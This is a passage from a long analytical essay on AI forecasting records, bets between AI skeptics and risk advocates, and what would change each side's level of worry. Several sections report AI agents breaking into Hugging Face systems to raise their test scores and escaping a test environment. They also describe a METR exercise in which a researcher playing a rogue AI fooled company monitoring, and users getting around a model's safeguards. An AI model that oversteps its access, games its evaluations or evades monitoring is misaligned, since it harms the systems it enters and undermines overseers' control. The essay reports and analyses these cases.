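Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In their update of November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given such an AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The November estimates of the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. Lifland and colleagues also calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the 2025 scenario had predicted for five months later.

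Although a risk advocate himself, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raised a more basic objection. METR had measured how fast AI research was going, but its findings did not address the main argument of people who expect superintelligence to take decades, which is that an AI that excels at AI research would still lack the data to master everything else.

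Tadepalli also doubted that AI was helping researchers as much as they reported. He calculated that if it made each of them seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. He calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with an older model, not with having no AI, so the answer understates the total benefit. But the gap between 1.3 and 7 is so large that at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

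Tadepalli also called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". That poorly describes Kokotajlo, who postponed his date four times between February 2025 and January 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also revised in both directions in two of its publications. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his chance of early automation because progress had not been unusually fast. The next year, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected faster progress and explained that he had underestimated AI on tasks whose results are easy to check. He had thought AI could handle such tasks at about 4 times the length METR's figures suggested, but the true ratio was around 20.

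Judged by the five questions, *AI 2027* has not moved the goalposts. The year 2027 hasn't begun, so the original forecast can't have failed yet, and the forecasters announced their revisions and gave reasons for most of them. Critics can fairly complain about how far the dates swing. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was nine years away. Ten months later, he gave it at least a 35 percent chance of arriving within fourteen months. A single date is a poor basis for planning when forecasters' estimates move that much, and Lifland's range of 2027 to 2070 was a better guide to what he knew.

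### Dates that failed

Yudkowsky's earliest predicted dates were wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that in 1999, when he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

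That is a public admission, but it is sweeping and doesn't explain what was wrong with the dates. The first forecast was a warning about nanotechnology and the second was a plan for building AI, so neither was a failed prediction that AI would kill everyone. They are still evidence that he was once very overconfident about how soon a technology would arrive.

More recent failures come from people with companies to promote. Elon Musk forecast in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which Jessica Taylor graded as mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". This is close to the pattern critics describe, since the deadline moved back a year as it approached. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three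 to six months, which Taylor marked false.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser with no AI model to sell, expected AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage to arrive in 2025. Taylor graded this "likely false". She found that most of the forecasts she had collected about 2025 overestimated AI's abilities, but noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions.

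### How other forecasters did

Studies that ask everyone the same questions avoid that bias, and they mostly show the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. (Yudkowsky had given it at least 16 percent in his bet with Christiano.) Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, and the experts gave 24.6 percent.

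Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group forecast benchmark scores well, but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Those who expected AI able to do every job by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

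In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI researchers somewhat slower. Only company heads had been too optimistic. He suggested that when they say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to eighteen.

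The largest error he found was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its AI agents.

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
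| Survey reviewed by Epoch AI | Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey reviewed by Epoch AI | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Survey reviewed by Epoch AI | Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
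| Todd, August 2025 | AI solves a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 | 7% chance | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | Annualized revenue of the top AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have also graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and in August to between 70 and 90. At 65 percent, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their misses include the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. It apparently hadn't done so by August 2026.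 Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made.

Kokotajlo's earlier record was even better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Astral Codex Ten judged that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Some developments came sooner than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years before he expected, and AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy three years early. OpenAI hired him in 2022. But he didn't publish the sequel he had promised, about 2027 and beyond, until *AI 2027*. The 2021 forecast therefore stopped just before the period that matters most for catastrophe, and Kokotajlo considered *AI 2027* the more speculative of the two.

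### Recht's objection to the charts

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) argued in *The Doom Franchise* that charts and simulations give prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compared *AI 2027* to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and to *The Limits to Growth*, which supported similar fears with a computer model. He also said that technical forecasts shut out people who can't argue about the model but will have to live with the resulting policies.

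The AI Futures Project's record gives him some support. Its models involve many choices that the data don't settle, such as the three-year requirement that Kokotajlo cut to one. In August its forecasters were reassured that three methods gave similar dates, though they admitted in a note to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. Less than three months later, METR's findings were unexpected under all of its models. A reader who took the curves as measurements would have trusted them too much. But readers could see that the models had failed only because the project had published exact probabilities instead of just writing that AI might speed up soon.

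Recht also called scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they take what AI companies plan to build and present it as a prediction. That may explain some of their accuracy, but it doesn't make them less believable. If companies with trillions of dollars intend to build superintelligence, their plans are a reason to think it might happen.

### Why good capability forecasts don't settle the danger

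Suppose two forecasters each give superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. One thinks there is a 90 percent chance it would kill everyone, and the other thinks the chance is 1 percent. If it arrives in 2029, they deserve equal credit for the date, but the date isn't evidence for either estimate of the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate participants in the 2022 tournament had been on short-term questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. Only 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and many of those had nothing to do with AI, so a connection could still show up later.

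Faster progress than expected undermines one reason for not worrying, which is that dangerous AI is decades away. It doesn't count against people who expect powerful AI soon and think it will probably go well, such as Barnett. In a 2025 prediction that Taylor recorded, Barnett said he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029. If the scenario keeps matching events until then, both *AI 2027* and Barnett will have been right about those years.

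## What skeptics said would worry them, and what happened

Barnett used to expect much slower progress. In April 2022 he bet that AI would not reach certain milestones by 2026, and he conceded eleven months later. He still doesn't expect a catastrophe. Risk advocates such as Alexander find it maddening that skeptics stay calm as machines keep passing the tests.

Whether a skeptic's calm is inconsistent depends on what the skeptic said. "AI can't get an A on my exam" is a forecast about capability, while "I'll worry when AI gets an A on my exam" is a condition for alarm. Someone who made only the forecast, and got it wrong, should admit it and probably expect faster progress, but they never said they would worry. Williams thinks a responsible skeptic shouldn't confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", as Marcus did in a 2022 headline. That prediction has held up badly,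 but we can't infer from it what Marcus would fear if deep learning kept improving.

### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an unusually clear set of conditions for worrying about superintelligence. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence* reproduces his article along with a critic's comments. Etzioni proposed four "canaries", early warnings named after the birds miners once carried because bad air killed the birds first. He excluded victories at Go because he thought the engineers deserved the credit for framing the problem. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a computer from a human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already be at human level.

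| Canary | What Etzioni asked for | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing learning problems | AI that decides what to learn, collects the data and uses feedback, without people setting it up | Partly met: AI does much of the work of AI research, but people are still involved |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly met: driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but can't go everywhere a person can drive |
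| AI doctors | Abilities close to a human doctor's across the whole job | Not met for the whole job |
| Conversation | A substantive dialogue with an assistant like Alexa on a rich topic | Met, by GPT-4 at the latest |

Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer. Etzioni wrote that it was hard to believe AI was poised to take over the world when it couldn't understand the word "it". Any current chatbot can tell that "it" in his sentence means the trophy.

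Etzioni also said that if a canary collapsed, people should design off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross, and that they would have "ample time" to do so. Until then, he agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. So if a canary collapses, Etzioni is committed to preparing, but not to expecting extinction.

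Etzioni's critic accepted most of the canaries but disagreed that they would leave ample time to prepare. The critic argued that an AI that could do a doctor's whole job would be close to human level, and that preparing for human-level AI might take many years. Writing as COVID-19 spread, the critic said that by Etzioni's reasoning, a government could cut its disease-control budget until an epidemic had begun. Though more worried than Etzioni, the critic agreed that AI probably wouldn't learn to frame its own learning problems, one of the canaries, within ten years.

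More than three years have passed since AI reached the level of conversation that skeptics had named as a warning sign, and in July 2026 OpenAI still couldn't keep its own agents inside a test. Human-level AI may be far enough off to leave time to develop reliable controls, but the first few years after that warning sign did not produce them.

Etzioni's current position is closer to his 2020 promise than his critics might expect. In October 2026 he debated the physicist Max Tegmark. By his account in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), they disagreed about whether OpenAI's breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. He had said a dead canary would call for roughly this kind of precaution. On the five questions, he stated his own criterion and events met at least part of it, but supporting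 precautions doesn't amount to dropping it. He could remove the remaining doubt by saying which of the four canaries he counts as dead.

### Remarks that set no test

Ng never said what in AI would correspond to the first settlers landing on Mars, so his comparison doesn't set a condition for alarm, though it is often quoted as if it did. Etzioni quoted Ng and gave a threshold, but it was Etzioni's own, and Ng can't be held to it.

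Yann LeCun came closer to setting a test. In May 2024 he wrote on X that before anyone rushed to control AI much smarter than people, they would need at least a hint of how to design something smarter than a house cat. He has long argued that language models lack a cat's grasp of the physical world. There is no agreed measure of a cat's intelligence, so it would be hard to prove LeCun wrong if he said his condition was still unmet.

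A cat's physical competence may also be the wrong benchmark, because AI could become dangerous before reaching it. When Barnett offered his bet, he said he would be baffled by anyone who thought human-level AI was imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. One person replied that an AI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to wash a dish. Another, whose post had provoked the bet, argued that driving and handling objects require excellent models of the physical world, whereas an AI could improve itself mainly by being superb at software engineering. Since then, AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in housework.

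Events can still test other skeptics' arguments. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, so their progress ends up roughly linear. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI's own help, is some evidence against him, but one doubling over about a year could also happen shortly before a bottleneck starts to matter. If the pace doubles again and again as AI takes over more of the research, that will be strong evidence against Chollet's argument. Hanson argued that gains would spread among many firms. It would count against his argument if one company left the others far behind, but so far none has.

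### The bet against short timelines

In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet in response to a post that claimed a better than 30 percent chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound an alarm. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, and the pair bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. Tomás B. accepted with $500 against their $500 and a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted with $1,500 against their $500 and a deadline of January 1, 2030.

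Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had missed.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25 percent, and the trend pointed above 90 within a few years |
| A training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have been enough to lose |
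| Over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems needed no real insight |
| Over 80 percent on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Still suspected he was right |
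| A Tesla that drives itself 100,000 miles per major mistake | Human drivers do better than he had realized |

The first setback came in mid-2022, when a Google model did so well on the MATH benchmark that Barnett cut his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50 percent. He conceded both bets on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu followed on December 23. They were right to concede early, because two milestones were enough to lose, and by the second half of 2025 AI had reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones, including the Olympiad gold. It had not reached the dishes or Tesla milestones.

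The odds make the defeat look less embarrassing. When Barnett agreed to the bets, he wrote that he would probably lose the 2030 one. He stood to win $1,500 or lose $500, so even a 40 percent chance of winning was worth $300 on average. Several readers objected that the bet didn't contradict the original post, since someone could believe in a 30 percent chance of imminent danger without being more than 50 percent sure of two milestones by 2026, or more than 75 percent sure by 2030. The post's author retracted it, mainly because it had not been constructive, and called the bet a better way to conduct the argument.

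Afterward a reader told Barnett that he now had to accept the short timelines he had bet against, and he declined. He had said when he made the bets that there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a large effect on the economy, so he wasn't inventing the distinction to escape a loss. He did change his forecasts, though. His median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that scores very well on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. On a prediction market page about the bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he admitted that his timelines had been "simply too long". He later expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, while his colleague Ege Erdil expected at least 30 to 35.

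Barnett answers the fifth question better than almost anyone on either side. He conceded early and publicly, paid, and explained item by item where his reasoning had gone wrong. None of the seven milestones was a condition for believing that AI would kill everyone.

### Caplan's exams

In January 2023 Barnett took the optimistic side of a different bet, against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise, and said that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria.

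By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A-minus on at least five, Barnett wins $500. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks the grading is unfair.

Caplan's expectations proved wrong within three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the exam ChatGPT nearly failed, enough for the fourth-highest mark in the class. He would have predicted a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had graded the same exam and also given an A, though not by a wide margin.

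Caplan first suspected that his blog post had leaked into the training data. Friends assured him it hadn't, and he then ran a better check by testing GPT-4 on his latest exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) reports that he gave it 74 points out of 90, with an A starting at 50. He introduced the results with the story of doubting Thomas.

Caplan still declined to concede, because he thought he had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That estimate is reasonable. If an AI gets an A nine times out of ten and the exams are independent, it will get at least five As on six exams about 89 percent of the time, which leaves Caplan an 11 percent chance. The formal deadline is still two years away, and later models are far better than GPT-4, so his chances now should be lower.

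The exam tested whether AI was overhyped, not whether it was dangerous, and Caplan accepted the result. One of his readers doubted that it measured anything useful, because exam performance overlaps little with the skills people need at work. GPT-4's marks partly support that reader. It got full marks for recalling what the economists Krugman and Landsburg had written, but 3 out of 10 on a question that required applying supply and demand to car mechanics' wages. The best objection to Caplan's original method came from another reader, who said that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95 percent of the time but will miss every one that transforms the world.

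### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus has been offering bets for years. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's predictions about AGI. Marcus also offered to bet against Musk's 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any single human, and his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reported that an investor had offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Musk's forecast failed, so Marcus would have won, and this should be recorded alongside the bets that Barnett and Besiroglu lost.

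The bet that someone did accept is harder for Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 30, 2024) lists ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage agreed on. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needed to be about 91 percent sure of winning for these odds to make sense.

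Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult can do or learn:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it without inventing anything;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write an engaging short biography or obituary without made-up facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two tasks require an expert. AI must write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain English. The last four require the best people in the world. AI must write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. It must also convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

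Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two of the tasks. If the judges find that AI can't write a great book or a great screenplay, it must succeed at all the others, and the bet may then depend on what they count as a Nobel-caliber discovery. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams considers possibly the most important advance in mathematics in a century. The OpenAI result fits the bet's wording better because the Riemann proof had a human collaborator, but the judges would have to accept mathematics as science.

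A reader of the announcement thought the terms favored Marcus, because the books, screenplays and discoveries go well beyond what most people mean by general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage had agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI was general. If Brundage wins, Marcus will therefore have to concede a point about capability, but not about extinction, which the terms don't mention. He already worries about rapid progress without major progress on aligning AI with human values, as he wrote in a note to the bet.

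### Growth and the end of the world

If Narayanan has a condition for becoming worried, it must concern the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor called electricity and the internet "normal" technologies too, so AI could change nearly everything over several decades without contradicting their view. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Better test scores are hardly evidence against their view, but very fast economic change would be, because Narayanan expects AI to spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies.

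*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) sets out a bet on whether real US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't, of which Ho put up $200,000. The break-even probability is therefore 20 percent. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. Growth has come nowhere near 15 percent so far, and a skeptic who wanted a clear condition for alarm could reasonably use this one.

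Caplan also has a longer-term bet with Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compared AI to electricity or the internet and said it would take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically good or dramatically bad effects by the end of 2044. Caplan himself judges whether the conditions plausibly came true.

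Caplan has also bet directly against extinction. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay him with a profit if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030. Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Caplan acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at extinction ("Bah!").

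The bet is weaker evidence of his confidence than the exclamation. If Caplan could have earned 5 percent a year above inflation elsewhere, his $250 would have grown to about $300 by 2030. A 60 percent chance of getting $500 is worth the same amount, so the bet is good for him unless the chance of doom is above 40 percent, and a fairly worried person could have made it. The bet also can't serve as a condition for alarm, because only the end of the world would prove Caplan wrong, and nobody would be left afterward.

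### Who became more worried

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about both AI's capability and its danger. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that only a program with general intelligence would ever be able to beat everyone at chess. When Deep Blue showed otherwise, he said he had been wrong to think chess required deep thought, but he still believed machines were a long way from real thinking. But in a 2023 interview, he said language models had overturned beliefs he had held for most of his life, and that he was frightened that AI would soon eclipse humanity.

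He had never said he would be afraid when a machine could converse, so his fear did not meet a condition he had set. He could have reused his excuse from 1997 and said that conversation, like chess, had turned out not to require thought, but he decided that the excuse was not good enough to use again.

Geoffrey Hinton's change was also sudden. He had spent decades building neural networks and had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he left Google to talk freely about the dangers, and said he now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years. Unlike Barnett and Caplan, he became more worried as his timeline shortened.

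Williams has moved partway toward the risk advocates. He thinks the arguments for skepticism show at most that the advocates are wrong about speed and scale, and that skeptics have to allow that the advocates might be right about those too. He wants that possibility to weigh heavily in collective decisions. This concession is more about policy than about probability, and a skeptic can make it without becoming more worried.

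Many other skeptics have not changed their views. In October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a public debate with Alexander as too confrontational and set out his arguments in writing instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject was dishonorable. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom, which allows someone to treat a security breach as a serious safety problem without changing their estimate of extinction risk.

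The Hugging Face break-in tested this attitude. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argued, much as the security experts Woodward and Thomas did, that the AI had done what a hacking test calls for and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. His explanation works well for one company's hacking test but less well as incidents add up, and PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported similar events at Anthropic and Meta. Perhaps all three companies are sloppy. But Newport's reasoning suggests that he, or anyone who agrees with him, could count an AI breaking into systems during work unrelated to hacking as a reason to worry.

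### When "the test was easy" is a good excuse

The best defense of skeptics who stayed calm is that a machine can pass a test because the test was easier than it looked. In 2022, Barnett concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a set of difficult competition problems. After Google's result, he downloaded the problems and found that a large share were routine, some simple enough for an ordinary calculator program. The earlier record of 6.9 percent, which had made the test seem hard, came from a version of GPT-2.

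Skeptics can be justified in staying calm after AI passes a test they said would worry them, provided they are right that the test was easier than they had thought. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that very dangerous AI is close. You expect AI to pass the test with 95 percent probability if dangerous AI is close, and 50 percent if it isn't. A pass should then raise your estimate from 20 percent to 32. If you then find that an AI nowhere near dangerous would have passed 90 percent of the time, the pass should raise your estimate only to 21 percent.

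Skeptics tend to examine a test closely only after a machine has passed it. Barnett did this, and said he was embarrassed. Saying the test was flawed also becomes a weaker excuse each time someone uses it. If you gave AI an even chance on each of five unrelated tests, the chance of it passing them all was 1 in 32. If it did, it's more likely that you underestimate AI, and will be surprised by the sixth test too, than that all five tests were flawed. Barnett reached much the same conclusion about himself, saying he was shocked to have reasoned badly about almost every item on his list.

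A skeptic who says a test was too easy can be asked for a harder one. One of Barnett's readers did this by offering to bet again, at the same odds, on anything that measured what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and knew of no other good dataset. That was honest, but it left him without a test for a while. Marcus and Brundage handled their changes better. They dropped an earlier challenge about cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because they didn't want the bet to depend on robotics, and they narrowed the task about proofs after a mathematician objected to it. They published both changes, with reasons, three years before the deadline.

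## What would make risk advocates worry less, and how the two camps compare

Marcus and Brundage wrote down ten tasks to settle a disagreement about how capable AI will be. In 2024 Barnett tried to get a similar commitment from Yudkowsky about how dangerous AI is.

### Barnett's two tests

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Barnett described two observations and asked Yudkowsky whether either would contradict his theory.

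One was an obedient agent. Barnett imagined a model about as intelligent as a person in the top 1 percent on long computer tasks. It could learn Minecraft in a few hours of play, work in a variety of remote jobs and pursue a goal for several months. It would generally do what people meant, show no sign of blatant disobedience, and let them switch it off or change its parameters.

The other was that AIs would automate a wide range of work, including scientific research, and that this would lead to nanotechnology good enough to make strawberries that are identical cell by cell. You could buy these strawberries in a store, and everyone would still be alive. Yudkowsky has often used copying a strawberry as his example of a limited task that only a very powerful AI could do.

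Yudkowsky went on arguing with Barnett about whether anyone could install a good judge of outcomes in an AI, but he doesn't seem to have said whether either observation would change his mind.

The AI systems of 2026 exceed the obedient agent in some ways and fall short of it in others. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, which hardly anyone in the top 1 percent could do. But there is little evidence that a model can keep to one goal for months, and in November even forecasters who expect fast progress were unsure whether AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

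Whether models are obedient enough depends on how strictly you read Barnett. They "generally" carry out instructions as people intend, but "without any evidence" of disobedience is a much higher standard, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face failed it. A model that misbehaved once in a million requests would be remarkably obedient, yet it would still cause a thousand incidents in a billion requests. Barnett would have to choose an acceptable rate before anyone could score obedience.

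Companies can still switch their models off, as Anthropic did in June when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. That hardly tests whether a model would accept shutdown if it could prevent it, because a chatbot doesn't control the servers it runs on. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to evade the monitoring this way. Today's models may therefore accept oversight partly because they can't escape it.

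That possibility also limits what we could learn from the obedient agent. An AI biding its time would accept shutdown too, so Yudkowsky could keep his theory unless he had predicted beforehand that trouble would appear by that level of ability.

The strawberry is a much better test of the theory, since AIs that run science and build nanotechnology would presumably have the means to kill people. Nothing like it exists yet. The result would also come very late, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to see it.

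### What other advocates have asked for

Vojta Kovarik's condition for worrying less is the easiest to check of those that risk advocates have stated. He asked for a model that users can't talk out of its rules, even without extra filters. Researchers can test for that now, and no model has clearly passed. Fable 5 relies on the kind of filter Kovarik excluded, and Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards anyway.

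AI could meet Soares's condition, passing certain thresholds without a sharp left turn, before superintelligence exists. But he never specified the thresholds, so nobody else can tell whether AI has passed any.

Carlsmith finds the scarcity of cases like Sydney somewhat reassuring, and would be alarmed if an AI went rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit that description well, because the agents were trying to raise their test scores, a motive people can easily understand. By Carlsmith's standard, the break-in is a serious failure of control but not evidence of alien goals.

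Christiano, unusually, gave numbers. He put the chance of AI winning an Olympiad gold medal at about 8 percent, and said a win would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. By those numbers, the absence of a win should have lowered that probability to about 28 percent. So he had a condition for worrying less, though a weak one, and it wasn't met because AI won gold. That condition concerned the speed of takeoff, and he has given no comparable figure for what would make him think alignment is easier.

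Other conditions concern what people do. MIRI's leaders expect extinction if governments don't step in, so a worldwide halt that inspectors could verify would lower their estimate of the risk. The Future of Life Institute would lift its proposed ban on superintelligence given scientific agreement and public support, and pollsters could measure both before anyone built it. Neither the halt nor the agreement exists. Mowshowitz, writing in November 2026 about AI that improves itself, mentioned that governments might stop the laboratories or the laboratories might stop by choice. He also gave technical reasons the danger might arrive later, such as a bottleneck that slows research. A bottleneck would appear in the figures that METR tracks, but it would only delay the danger.

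Risk advocates inside AI companies have mostly given general conditions for worrying less. Hubinger would presumably lower his estimate of the risk if Anthropic had a good plan for aligning superintelligence, but he didn't say what would make a plan good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Outsiders can observe progress on all three factors before superintelligence exists, but he didn't say how much would be enough.

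Anthropic's alignment researchers made a more detailed case in the August 2026 *Risk Report*. They argued that the company's models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone having noticed. They supported this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training methods used for the current models, and direct assessments of those models. They called hidden misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

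Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four reasons makes hidden misalignment three times less likely, together they make it 81 times less likely when no problem could undermine more than one of them, but only about three times less likely when the same problem could undermine them all. One possible shared problem, which Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, noted that the company also raised its overall rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

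### A threshold in a company's policy

Etzioni wrote down conditions under which people should start taking precautions, and some AI companies have done the same. The most detailed example here is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. It lists dangerous abilities and what Anthropic plans to do about each.

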